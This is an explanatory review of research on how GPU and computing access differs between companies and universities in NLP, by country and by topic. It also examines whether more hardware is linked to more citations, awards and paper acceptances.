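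Separating typical projects from the largest ones resolves most of the conflict. A typical company project uses somewhat more hardware than a typical university project, though the two groups overlap a great deal. Companies run almost all of the largest projects.

### What the 84.8% means

A simple comparison of company and university papers could mislead, because company papers might cluster in later years, when chips were faster, or in topics that need more GPUs. Chen and colleagues therefore used a regression, which estimates how much one factor matters while holding others constant. Their data are 5,357 papers that name both a chip and a count, and the model is:

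log₁₀(capacity) = constant + β × industry + year + topic + venue + error

"Industry" is 1 if any author has a company affiliation and 0 otherwise. The logarithm stops a few enormous clusters from determining the result. On this scale, an increase of 1 is a tenfold increase in capacity, and an increase of 0.301 is a doubling.

The estimate of β is 0.267, and 10 to the power 0.267 is about 1.85, which gives the 84.8% figure. If a university paper reports four A100s, or 1,248 TFLOP/s, a comparable paper with an industry author would be expected to report about 2,300 TFLOP/s, or seven to eight A100s. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 99%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

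Different reporting habits probably don't explain it either. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the sectors in how often papers name their hardware. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) compared how often industry and academic papers at five general AI conferences documented seven items, including hardware. Industry papers had the higher rate in 200 of the 378 comparisons by item, conference and year, and academic papers did in 177.

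The 84.8% still says little about any single paper. Year, topic, venue and international collaboration, which makes almost no difference, together explain 14.8% of the variation in log capacity. With industry participation in place of international collaboration, the figure is 19.1%. Knowing whether a company took part therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Given how widely capacity varies, a randomly chosen industry paper would out-rank a comparable university paper about six times in ten. (This is a rough calculation, which assumes that log capacity follows a bell curve.)

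### Company papers and mixed papers

Many industry papers also have university authors. To separate these from papers written by industry alone, Chen and colleagues fitted a second model that included several features of a paper's authorship. The coefficients were 0.474 for industry participation, −0.299 for collaboration between industry and academia, and 0.057 for any collaboration across sectors.

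The negative coefficient is easy to misread. It does not mean that mixed teams have less hardware than universities, because a mixed paper also gets the industry coefficient. The three have to be added up before converting them:

| Paper | Sum of coefficients | 10 to that power | Difference from a university-only paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| University only | 0 | 1 | None |
| Industry only | 0.474 | 2.98 | +198% |
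| Industry and university | 0.474 − 0.299 + 0.057 = 0.232 | 1.71 | +71% |

These figures compare papers with the same number of organisations and the same international status. But a mixed paper has at least two organisations, and the model adds 0.085 for each unit of log(1 + number of organisations). If that is a natural logarithm, a mixed paper with two organisations has about 85% more capacity than a paper from a single university.

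Industry-only papers thus report roughly three times the capacity of university papers, but they are rare. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, classified the affiliations in 58,687 papers from NLP conferences, workshops and journals. Of the 16,226 papers with an industry-affiliated author, only 1,574, or about one in ten, had no other kind of affiliation. If the proportion is similar in Chen and colleagues' sample, the 84.8% applies mostly to mixed teams.

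The hardware reported by a mixed academic and industry team could belong to either side. Academics may be borrowing their co-authors' clusters, or companies may be choosing to work with the best-equipped university labs. Either would produce this pattern, so the regression doesn't show that a company partner would raise a given lab's capacity by 71%.

### How three studies can all be right

The studies use different statistics, and with data this uneven the choice matters a lot. Suppose each sector publishes five papers, all using the same chip:

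| | GPUs in each paper | Median | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University papers | 1, 2, 4, 4, 8 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Industry papers | 1, 2, 4, 8, 80 | 4 | 5.5 | 19 |
| Industry relative to university | | Equal | 1.8 times | 5 times |

The geometric mean corresponds to the regression because it comes from averaging logarithms. From the same ten papers, one could correctly report that the sectors are equal, that industry has 82% more hardware, or that it has five times as much.

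In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) collected the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. The average peak speed was five times higher in papers with industry authors than in papers without them. They also found that some industry teams had much the same resources as academics, while around 30% had better infrastructure than the best academic set-ups. Their fivefold difference may be larger than Chen and colleagues' 1.85 partly because of the different conferences and the lack of controls for topic, but an ordinary mean would give a larger figure even on identical data.

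Hao and colleagues come closer to comparing medians by using a rank-based test, which checks whether papers in one group tend to rank higher than papers in another, regardless of by how much. The only significant difference was that papers on pretraining used more GPUs than papers on later stages. The difference between sectors was not significant, but they do not report its size or a confidence interval, so a modest difference remains possible.

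About 1,100 of their papers give a GPU count, and if industry papers reported at the same rate as the rest, some 240 of these would come from industry. That should usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the NLP papers, so a small sample is not a convincing explanation for their result. Extraction errors could have blurred the gap, and their definition of industry, discussed below, could have shrunk it further.

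The industry lead that Hao and colleagues describe comes from a separate analysis of how each institution's computing resources relate to the number of papers it produces. The number of GPUs had no consistent relationship with paper output in either sector. When they measured computing power in TFLOP/s, institutions with more of it tended to produce more papers, especially in industry, and companies dominated the top of the range. This is consistent with a gap that comes mainly from faster chips at a few very well-equipped companies, and it does not contradict a finding that most papers in the two sectors use similar hardware.

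### The survey's two tests

Lee and colleagues divided their respondents into five groups: students, postdocs, academic heads of labs, researchers at small companies and researchers at large ones.

Lee and colleagues first ran a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the GPU counts and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher. The test statistic was 16.976, well above the 9.488 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the groups had equal access, a result this high would occur about 0.2% of the time. They write that equality between the groups "cannot be rejected", although their own test rejects it at the 5% level.

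They then compared the groups in pairs, using a version of the t-test, which compares averages. Because each of the ten comparisons could produce a false positive, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and no pair met it. The p-value was 0.083 for large companies against academic heads of labs and 0.085 for large companies against small ones, so neither difference would have been significant at 0.05.

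The two tests can disagree because an average is unreliable when one or two people have an enormous number of GPUs. Suppose ten academics have four GPUs each, nine company researchers have eight each, and a tenth has 3,000. Every company researcher has at least twice as many as any academic, a difference that a rank-based test would easily detect. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.34 because the company average depends almost entirely on one person. The real survey data were similar, with one respondent reporting 3,000 GPUs.

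The survey is evidence that access differed between some of the five groups, but it doesn't establish which ones, and it doesn't show that companies and universities had equal access. It also gives a good reason not to treat industry as a single group, as the regression does when it counts both a three-person start-up and Google as industry. Large companies had the highest proportion of unusually well-equipped respondents and the widest spread, while researchers at small companies had few GPUs.

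### Who counts as industry

Hao and colleagues classify a paper by its senior author's first-listed institution alone, so they count some papers that used company hardware as academic, which makes the sectors look more alike. For example, a PhD student might spend a summer at Google, train a model on its cluster, and write the paper with a university professor as senior author. Hao and colleagues would count that paper as academic, while Chen and colleagues would count it as industry if it listed Google among the student's affiliations.

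A single affiliation is a poor guide to an NLP researcher's access to resources, because many students and faculty also have ties to industry. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, searched online for the CVs and web pages of 681 authors from the 2022 ACL conference. Among students with information available, 74% had held an industry scholarship or a company internship. Among faculty, 66% had received industry funding. These figures do not show that any particular experiment used company GPUs.

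Academia is also uneven. Abdalla and colleagues summarise *The De-democratization of AI* (Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, 2020), a study of 171,000 papers from many computer science conferences. It found that industry participation had grown over time, but that the collaborations were mostly between large companies and universities in the top 50 of the QS World University Rankings. Although the study counted authors and did not measure hardware, if company partners do bring computing power, much of it has gone to universities that were already well placed.

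Abdalla and colleagues examined 78,187 NLP papers and found that the share with an author from a big technology company rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. They counted only the 100 largest technology firms listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which left out private companies such as OpenAI.

Bosten and Kleinberg identified companies by brand names and by abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH", and got a much higher figure of 36% for 2022. The share peaked that year but was still above a third in 2024. They also used a narrower set of venues, so their definition of a company may not explain the whole difference. Both studies show that industry's presence grew considerably from about 2018. In Chen and colleagues' collection, it was highest at conferences. From 2000 to 2024, 35% of EMNLP papers, 32% of ACL papers and 30% of NAACL papers had an industry author, compared with 18% of workshop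 papers.

At the five general AI conferences studied by Coakley and colleagues, the share of papers with industry authors peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found that academic institutions produced the most AI preprints throughout 2021 to 2025, while the yearly total grew from 12,520 to 44,832.

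Maganur and Kejriwal also found fewer mixed teams than there would be if authors chose partners at random. Mixed teams could still write most of industry's NLP papers, because random choice would produce many mixed teams. If a quarter of all authors worked in industry and each paper had four randomly chosen authors, 68% of papers would be mixed. The shortfall suggests that co-authorship spreads company hardware less widely than it could.

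A falling share of papers need not mean a falling share of computing power, since companies may simply be publishing less.

### The largest models

Models are better evidence than conference papers about the largest-scale work, because researchers can often estimate a model's training compute even when its developer hasn't disclosed it. Besiroglu and colleagues used a dataset of 650 notable machine-learning models, meaning ones that were highly cited, historically important or better than any earlier model. They called a model large-scale if its training used more compute than three-quarters of the models of its time.

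Academic labs produced around 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. Industry-only teams trained around 81% of them in 2022.

The gap was wider among the biggest models. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone produced 16 and universities working alone produced one. The most compute-intensive model that an academic-led team had trained on unlabelled data, as language models are, was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Even with supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government facility, the team used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest industry model.

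Industry's lead has since become almost total. Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI, which maintains the list, identified none from academia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these figures for 2025, also from Epoch AI:

| Developer | Notable models in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5.3% |
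| Academia | 1 | 1.1% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |

The 91.6% covers all notable models, while the 81% covers only the most compute-intensive quarter, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In the table, only eight of the 95 models came from anyone other than industry alone. A quarter of 95 is about 24, so even if all eight were among the 24 most compute-intensive models, industry-only teams would have trained two-thirds of that group. The true share is probably far higher, since Stanford HAI notes that the models with the most training compute come from industry.

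A few companies also account for a large share within industry. OpenAI released 19 of the notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total. These counts partly reflect how often each company releases a new version. Epoch AI also selects the models by hand, so the list does not include every model.

Besiroglu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the divide. Companies have more money and can employ engineers who specialise in running large clusters, while university projects often depend on individuals or small teams. Many of the leading AI companies are also cloud providers or have partnerships with one, which gives them free or discounted computing. Academic research is also more varied, and much of it does not need a large model. Universities' research interests therefore partly explain why they are almost absent from the list, but preference alone is unlikely to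 explain a hundredfold gap in computing.

This is consistent with the modest difference between typical papers, because companies could train all the largest models and still have little effect on the median paper. Epoch AI lists about a hundred notable models a year, while ACL, EMNLP and NAACL together published an average of more than 2,300 main-conference papers a year from 2020 to 2025. In Hao and colleagues' collection, about three-quarters of the foundation-model papers had an academic senior author.

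### High-capacity papers by country

Chen and colleagues compared countries in a similar way. They calculated what share of the papers involving each country fell in the top fifth of their year by reported capacity. If hardware were distributed the same way everywhere, each country's share would be near 20%.

Of the papers involving China, 30.4% were in the top fifth, the highest share. Papers involving Canada, the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were also more likely than average to be in the top fifth. The shares for South Korea, Singapore, Australia and France were slightly above 20%, and those for Israel, Spain and Switzerland were below 20%.

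The 30.4% is the share of China's papers that are high-capacity, not China's share of all high-capacity papers or of the world's hardware. A country with only ten papers would score almost the same if three of them were in the top fifth.

A paper counts once for every country with a participating institution, so a collaboration between Beijing, Boston and Singapore counts in full for China, the United States and Singapore. As a result, several countries can each have more than 20% of their papers in the top fifth by hardware. Suppose there are ten papers, and the two with the most hardware are both collaborations between China and the United States. If four of the other eight are purely Chinese and four purely American, each country has two of its six papers in the top fifth, or 33%. The effect is probably small in practice, because international papers reported only 7% more capacity than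 others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Chance matters more for countries with few papers. A country with 50 papers and no real advantage or disadvantage would commonly have a share between about 9% and 31%, so a small difference from 20% may be due to chance.

The comparison also does not adjust for what each country's researchers work on or who employs them. Papers on code models and on agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps, report much more capacity than papers on grammar or sentiment. A country that specialises in code models and agents would rank higher even if its labs were no better equipped. Employment may explain part of Europe's lower position, but it cannot easily explain why China ranks above the United States. Among the ACL 2022 authors examined by Abdalla and colleagues, 35% in the United States, 31% in China and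 19% in Europe had company affiliations.

China's public research organisations may be part of that explanation. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese organisations trained a notable fraction of the large models made outside industry. They point to government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which offered funding and computing on a scale they call unrivalled. The gap between companies and other researchers may therefore be smaller in China, which would put more Chinese papers in the top fifth even if no single project were exceptionally large.

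### Why this is not national computing power

A country's share of high-capacity papers depends on how many of its papers pass a threshold, regardless of how far they pass it. A paper that reports 10,000 GPUs counts the same as one that just reaches the top fifth. Papers that name no hardware and projects that companies never publish do not count.

The United States ranks ahead of China in model releases, reversing the order above. According to Stanford HAI, the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China produced 30. It also reports that American models continued to use more computing, though their developers' lack of disclosure makes recent comparisons uncertain. American companies could have far more hardware in total while a larger share of Chinese conference papers use clusters of moderate size.

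Affiliations also don't show where a machine is or who owns it. The pilot of America's National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In the data, a paper by one of those teams looks the same as a paper from a university with its own cluster. A researcher in one country can also rent GPUs in another. Hao and colleagues assigned multinational companies to the country of their headquarters, so a paper from a Google lab in Zurich would count as American.

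China's high share is weak evidence about whether US export controls have worked. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but labs could keep using chips they already had, and papers tend to name hardware that is several years old. The capacity measure also misses one of the controls' early effects. NVIDIA responded to the first rules with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. They had the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as the originals, so a Chinese paper with eight H800s gets the same capacity figure as an American one with eight H100s.

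## Whether more hardware brings citations, awards and acceptance

A lab with more GPUs than its rivals has an advantage, but concentration reinforces itself only if that advantage helps the lab get more hardware. In the proposed loop, the lab runs larger experiments, so conferences accept its papers more often and other researchers cite them more. This recognition helps the lab attract grants and company partners, and the money buys more hardware. Sociologists call such a process cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, a name Robert Merton introduced in 1968 after a Bible verse that promises more to those who already have.

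Some links in this loop are much better supported than others. Chen and colleagues related hardware to citations and awards across thousands of NLP papers. Hao and colleagues compared accepted papers with rejected ones, but only at one conference. Neither team followed the same labs over time to see whether recognition led to more GPUs.

### Citations of the best-equipped papers

Chen and colleagues found that the top fifth of papers by reported capacity had 84–90% of the total capacity from 2020 to 2023 but received 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the paper awards.

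The difference between 84% and 32% is weak evidence that hardware matters little, because a large difference would appear even if hardware mattered a lot. If hardware and citations were unconnected, the top fifth would draw about 20% of citations. Its average paper actually received 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations as the average paper below it. To draw 84%, it would have needed 21 times as many, which would require citations to rise in proportion to hardware. Few people would expect 80 GPUs to bring ten times the citations of eight. Even if every tenfold increase in capacity doubled a paper's citations and nothing else mattered, a top fifth with 30 times the capacity of the rest would draw only about 41%.

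Chen and colleagues also looked at highly cited papers, meaning the top tenth for their conference and year. Of the best-equipped papers, 14.5% were highly cited, compared with 9.1% of the others. Chen and colleagues stress that the other 85.5% of the best-equipped papers were not highly cited, but by definition neither are about 90% of all papers, so 85.5% is somewhat better than normal. The best-equipped papers also make up a fifth of the total, so half of them would miss the top tenth even if hardware determined citations perfectly.

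| | If unrelated | Observed | If perfectly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-equipped papers that are highly cited | 10% | 14.5% | 50% |
| Highly cited papers that are among the best-equipped | 20% | 28.6% | 100% |

The overlap is therefore real but small, about a tenth of the way from chance to a perfect match. Other cut-offs gave similar results. The best-equipped papers were between 1.49 and 2.14 times as likely as the rest to be highly cited, with the highest ratios when "highly cited" meant the top 5%. These ratios may be slightly too low because Chen and colleagues treated papers that gave no GPU count as having one GPU, which probably put some well-equipped papers in the wrong group.

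### Comparing similar papers

Well-equipped papers might be cited more because they have more authors or cover more popular topics. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues ran a regression on 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave both a chip and a count. They ranked each paper by citations among papers on the same topic from the same year, starting with the least cited, and converted the rank to a percentile:

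percentile = (rank − 0.5) / number of papers in the group

In a group of 40 papers, the most cited one scores 39.5/40, or about the 99th percentile. The regression controlled for conference and year, topic, team size and number of organisations.

Ten times the capacity was associated with a rise of 3.52 percentile points (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77), or one or two places in a group of 40 papers. That is a modest rise when a team with four A100s would need 40 A100s to achieve it.

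The link looks stronger or weaker depending on how one measures citations:

| Outcome | Difference with ten times the capacity |
|---|---|
| Percentile within the NLP topic and year | +3.5 points |
| Percentile within the broader field | +1.3 points |
| Expected number of citations | +61% |
| Chance of being in the top 10% | +3.8 points |
| Chance of being in the top 5% | +4.0 points |

The 61% comes from a model of average citations, which depend heavily on a few very highly cited papers. A percentile gives these papers much less weight, because a paper that already ranks first gains nothing from another thousand citations. The results suggest that better-equipped teams have more very highly cited papers, while their ordinary papers do only slightly better. A typical paper has about a 5% chance of reaching the top 5%, so an extra 4.0 points would nearly double that chance. This could matter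 for the loop if funders and employers focus mainly on a researcher's best-known work.

The broader percentile comes from OpenAlex, an open database of research papers with its own classification of fields. The interval for this measure runs from −0.46 to 2.98, so the data are consistent with no link. One possible explanation is that papers from leading conferences already rank high in a broad field and have little room to rise, but Chen and colleagues did not establish the cause.

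When the analysis was repeated on 1,620 papers from Findings, ten times the capacity was associated with an increase of 4.6 points on the NLP percentile and 4.0 on the OpenAlex percentile, both clearly above zero. With the two sets of papers combined, the OpenAlex figure was 2.4 points. The weak result for main-conference papers therefore casts more doubt on the size of the link than on its existence.

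### What R² measures

Chen and colleagues also report that adding capacity to the regression raised its R² by only 0.0042. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variation left unexplained / total variation)

A model with an R² of 0 predicts no better than giving every paper the average, and one with an R² of 1 predicts every paper exactly. Capacity therefore explained an extra 0.42% of the variation in citation rank. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPU resources provide "only a limited standalone explanation of research influence". That is right as a statement about prediction, because it is hard to predict how a paper will rank from the number of GPUs its team had alone.

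R² measures how much of the variation in ranks hardware accounts for, not how much hardware helps. If a lottery gave half of all papers ten times the hardware, and this raised every winner's rank by exactly 3.5 percentile points, the lottery would account for only about 0.4% of the variation in ranks. Percentiles run from 0 to 100, so a shift of 3.5 points is small compared with the differences that already exist between papers.

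The other information about the papers didn't predict citations well either. In the 2,077 papers with the most complete data, conference, topic, team size and number of organisations together accounted for 9% of the variation. Adding the authors' past citations, the team's experience, the institution's visibility and the type of collaboration raised this only to 13%. These figures are low partly because the ranking compares papers within a topic and year, which removes most of the differences between topics.

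Errors in the capacity figures also make the link between hardware and citations, awards or acceptance look weaker, because random errors in a predictor pull its estimated effect towards zero. If half the variation in recorded capacity were noise, the estimated effect would be about half the true one.

### More GPUs, newer GPUs and awards

Chen and colleagues ran a second regression to separate the number of GPUs from the age of the chips. With chip generation held constant, ten times as many GPUs was associated with 4.57 more percentile points. With the number of GPUs held constant, using chips from NVIDIA's Ampere generation or later, which includes the A100, was associated with 4.16 more points. These figures don't show which matters more, because one describes a tenfold increase and the other a switch from older chips to newer ones. The number of GPUs had the more consistent link. Having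 more GPUs was also associated with a higher chance of reaching the top 10%, while the difference for newer chips could easily have been due to chance.

Of the 5,357 papers from 2020 to 2025 in the awards analysis, 111 won an award. Papers with ten times the computing capacity had a 0.86-percentage-point higher chance of winning, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Papers with ten times as many GPUs had a 1.33-percentage-point higher chance, and newer chips made almost no difference.

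Ordinary regression can be unreliable for events as rare as awards, so Chen and colleagues checked the result with Firth's method, which corrects for this. Papers with ten times as many GPUs had 1.71 times the odds of an award, with an interval from 1.19 to 2.44. That is the difference between a 2% chance and about a 3.4% chance. The relative difference is large, but it depends on 111 papers, and a few different decisions by award committees could change it noticeably. A large number of GPUs may also indicate a large, established lab.

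Hao and colleagues found a different pattern in papers on foundation models. Across institutions, average citations per paper correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, but more strongly with total speed in TFLOP/s. They don't report adjusting for a paper's year or conference, and both could matter. They counted citations in March 2025, when papers from 2022 had been out much longer than papers from 2024, and papers at machine-learning conferences tended to have more citations than papers at NLP conferences. Their results support a link between hardware and citations, but Chen and colleagues give the better estimate of its size.

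### Papers that never appear in the data

Chen and colleagues studied only papers that had passed peer review. This can hide a benefit of hardware if either a strong idea or a large experiment can get a paper accepted.

In a hypothetical pool of 400 submissions, half have a strong idea and half an ordinary one, and half of each group have large hardware. A paper with an ordinary idea and small hardware would get 10 citations. A strong idea adds 20, and large hardware adds 10. Reviewers accept every paper with a strong idea, large hardware or both.

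| | Average citations, small hardware | Average citations, large hardware | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Accepted papers | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In this example, hardware adds 10 citations to every paper, but the accepted papers show no difference in citations. Reviewers rejected every poorly equipped paper with an ordinary idea, so the poorly equipped papers that remain all have strong ideas. Real reviewers are far less consistent, and Chen and colleagues did find a difference, but this kind of selection would make their estimate too low.

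Their sample also leaves out papers that don't disclose their hardware and projects that researchers never started. More than half of Lee and colleagues' respondents could not run important experiments. Those experiments have no citations, so comparing published papers can't show what researchers lost by not running them.

Whole institutions can drop out in the same way. Ahmed and Wahed studied computer science conferences and concluded that companies and elite universities had crowded out universities ranked 201 to 500 in the world, according to the part of their abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI centralizing research influence?* (2020). To estimate the effect of deep learning, they compared what happened after its unexpected rise with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Their evidence that computing power was responsible is less direct, because it came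 from a separate analysis of the text of papers.

### Talent and prestige

Other factors could make hardware look more useful than it is. Talented researchers tend to win both citations and money for GPUs, and readers may cite a famous lab whatever it publishes. The head of a lab may also give the most GPUs to the most promising project, which would have done well anyway.

Chen and colleagues tested part of this by adding the authors' past citations and the other measures of experience and standing to their regression. On the 2,077 papers with these data, the estimate for ten times the capacity fell from 3.13 percentile points to 2.74, so the researchers' record and institution explain about an eighth of the link. Accounting for whether the authors had released materials such as code lowered the estimate further, to 2.65. Past citations measure talent and prestige imperfectly, so the full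 share could be larger. But the adjustment could also remove too much, because some of those citations may themselves result from earlier hardware, and holding them constant would then remove part of the loop being studied.

A company's network, reputation or funding may also explain some of the citations that seem to come from GPUs. Papers with industry authors report more hardware, and the main regression does not control for industry participation. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that industry researchers favour papers from their own sector more strongly than academics do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) links company funding to more citations.

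### Evidence from shared supercomputers

A fairer test would give some researchers more computing power for reasons unrelated to their talent. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, found something close to this in XSEDE, a programme that gave American academics access to supercomputers. A committee decided how much computing each project needed. Demand always exceeded supply, so every quarter the programme cut the recommended amounts by formula. Two projects with the same needs could get different amounts, depending on how much other people had requested.

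Across 711 XSEDE projects, a 10% larger computing allocation led to 15% more papers. The papers received fewer citations, though the quality of the journals didn't change. Boudou and McKeon suggest that this was because researchers shifted to less popular topics, where fewer people could cite the work. The result may not apply to an NLP lab that wants its first large cluster, because XSEDE served many sciences and its users already had access to a supercomputer.

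*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) studied a much bigger change, the arrival of the first computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. Similar universities got their computers years apart, partly because of the cost. Aldighieri and Malpassi also knew which subjects had relied most on manual calculation before computers existed, so they could compare these subjects with others at the same university and check whether the gap between them widened once the computer arrived.

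Ten years after computing hardware was installed, calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences produced about 15% more papers than other areas, and their papers had about 22% more citations. The gains were largest where researchers had known what to calculate but had no practical way to do it. By this reasoning, an NLP team would benefit from more GPUs if a lack of computing power is holding it back, and much less if it lacks ideas or data.

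In the same study, researchers who started using computers had 4.3 times as many citations as those who did not, even after adjustment for other known differences. This comparison can mislead because the adopters were also more experienced and published more, and many would have been ahead without a computer. The 4.3 figure covers a researcher's total citations and the 22% covers citations per paper, so the two are not directly comparable.

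Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output*, tested whether universities with their own supercomputers produced research more efficiently. They found a benefit in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and history, but none in computer science. Few historians use supercomputers, so the result for history suggests that the method may have picked up other advantages of these universities. The study also predates large language models, so it is weak evidence about NLP today.

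### Accepted and rejected papers

Of the eight conferences Hao and colleagues studied, only ICLR publishes its rejected and withdrawn papers. Their data therefore can't be used to work out how hardware affected acceptance at the other seven, including ACL and EMNLP. This makes the claim in their introduction, that greater access to GPUs is associated with "higher acceptance rates in eight conference venues", too broad for their data to support.

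At ICLR, the average rejected paper used fewer GPUs, with less total speed, and had fewer authors than the average accepted one. Hao and colleagues call the two distributions "very similar" and give neither the size of the difference nor a significance test. A few huge projects could produce the difference in averages, but if hardware mattered much for typical papers, the distributions should differ visibly.

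The study's totals are also inconsistent, putting the group of rejected papers at either 613 or 628. Foundation-model papers made up none of the rejected papers in 2022, 0.4% in 2023 and 11.9% in 2024, so nearly all the rejected papers in the comparison are from 2024. If the papers in this group disclosed GPU counts at the overall rate of about one in six, only around 100 had a figure to compare.

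Hao and colleagues removed 123 duplicates, which ICLR had rejected but another conference had accepted. These were probably among the better rejected papers. If they also used more hardware than the rest, removing them may have made the difference between accepted and rejected papers look larger.

The project web page by Hao, Huang and colleagues, *Chasing Compute*, lists a correlation between computing and "individual paper acceptance rates" among the main findings, while the paper's abstract instead reports a correlation with citations. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that accepted papers at one conference used more hardware on average. Even that difference could be due to larger and more experienced teams. Hao and colleagues cite an analysis of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022 that found review scores depended mainly on how novel and clear a paper seemed.

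### Reviewers who ask for larger experiments

Hardware can affect acceptance when reviewers ask for experiments that only some authors can afford. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 30.1% of the 312 respondents said that a reviewer had asked them for experiments that were too expensive for their budget in the previous three years. This had happened more than once to 77 respondents. Another 52.6% said it had not happened, and the rest were unsure.

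About two-thirds (65.9%) considered the criticism unjustified, meaning that their original experiments were enough to support the paper's main claims. Authors are not neutral judges of the reviews they receive, and a reviewer may have had good reason to doubt that a result from a small model would hold for a larger one. Still, 83.7% of all respondents wanted reviewers to explain what evidence any additional experiments would provide, far more than had received a request for experiments they could not afford. Only 41% wanted authors to justify how they spent their computing budgets.

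Lee and colleagues also asked people how often they felt that having more computing power would have led the community to value their work more, for example by accepting a paper. In response, 34.3% said "often" or "always", 34.3% said "sometimes", and 31.4% said "rarely" or "never".

These answers show that many researchers believe hardware affects acceptance, but not how often it does. Lee and colleagues didn't ask whether the papers were rejected. An author can satisfy a reviewer by explaining why an experiment is unnecessary, or submit the paper elsewhere. But more than half the respondents had been active in the field for five years or less, and some may have submitted too few papers to have run into the problem, so the share among people who submit regularly could be higher than 30.1%.

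The survey found no significant difference between companies and universities in whether reviewers had made such requests. These requests can still put poorer labs at a disadvantage, because a lab with 500 GPUs can more often do what the reviewer asks.

Some conferences have tried to limit any advantage that more hardware brings. EMNLP introduced an efficiency track in 2022, after 89.8% of survey respondents said they would consider submitting to one. COLM, a conference on language modelling, tells reviewers to remember that most researchers lack large-scale computing and that restricting such research to a few labs would "stifle innovation and understanding". Hao and colleagues note that ACL and EMNLP tell reviewers not to penalise simpler methods. None of these studies tested whether reviewers follow the advice.

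When reviewers ask for expensive experiments, they may now want results from a newer model instead of a larger training run. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that nearly half of NLP papers since 2023 use a commercial model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They warn that reviewers who expect results from the newest models can keep otherwise sound work from being accepted. They recommend that reviewers justify the need for a larger model or more computing before asking for it.

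### Does recognition bring more hardware?

The loop would keep widening the gap between labs only if the recognition earned with extra hardware brought in an even larger amount of hardware. Chen and colleagues found 61% more citations for ten times the capacity, which, taken at face value, works out at about 2% more citations for 10% more capacity. So for a lab with a 10% lead in hardware, the resulting 2% lead in citations would have to bring in more than 10% extra hardware. If it brought in only 2%, the next round would add 0.4%, and the lead would level off at about 12.5%.

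This calculation covers only citations per paper. Boudou and McKeon found that 10% more computing led to 15% more papers, so the loop could be stronger if funders reward the number of papers. Grants are also all or nothing, which can turn a small difference in reputation into a large difference in money. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, De Vaan and Van de Rijt compared young Dutch researchers who narrowly won a grant with others who narrowly missed one. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding. The study covered many sciences and did not measure what the researchers spent on computing.

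The University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* describes Apon's earlier research, which found that universities that invested in supercomputers went on to publish more and win more money from the National Science Foundation than they had in the past. But when a university did not keep up its investment, both funding and publications fell after only two years. Universities had to keep paying to maintain the advantage, which is easier for those that are already rich.

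## Whether hardware access decides research topics and the reuse of methods

A shortage of GPUs may affect which topics researchers choose and whether they can build on another group's method, before anyone cites their papers. If only groups with many GPUs could work on the growing topics, and groups with few couldn't use the results, the gap between them could widen even though extra hardware brings only modest gains in citations.

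### Which topics report the most hardware

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini assign each paper one of 29 topics based on its title and abstract. The label describes the main research problem, so a paper that uses a large language model to detect sentiment counts as sentiment analysis. Language-model agents, code models and language modelling were among the topics with the highest reported capacity, while papers on syntax, sentiment and discourse (how sentences connect into longer texts) reported much less.

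Part of this difference may come from timing. Most research on agents is recent, and chips have improved, so agent papers would look well equipped even if their labs were no better equipped than others at the time. Chen and colleagues therefore counted how many papers on each topic reached the top-tenth threshold for their own year. Many papers tie at that threshold, so 19.5% of all papers reached it. Papers on agents and code models still reached it far more often than average, while those on syntax, discourse and sentiment did so less often.

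The capacity figures show what hardware each topic's papers use, but not who chooses the topic. A lab with 64 GPUs may need only one to study syntax. A group with no GPUs can study agents through a paid API, and the figures leave such papers out. Capacity was also well above the median in human-centred NLP and in work on datasets and evaluation, which seldom involves training a large model but can still take a lot of memory when it compares many trained models.

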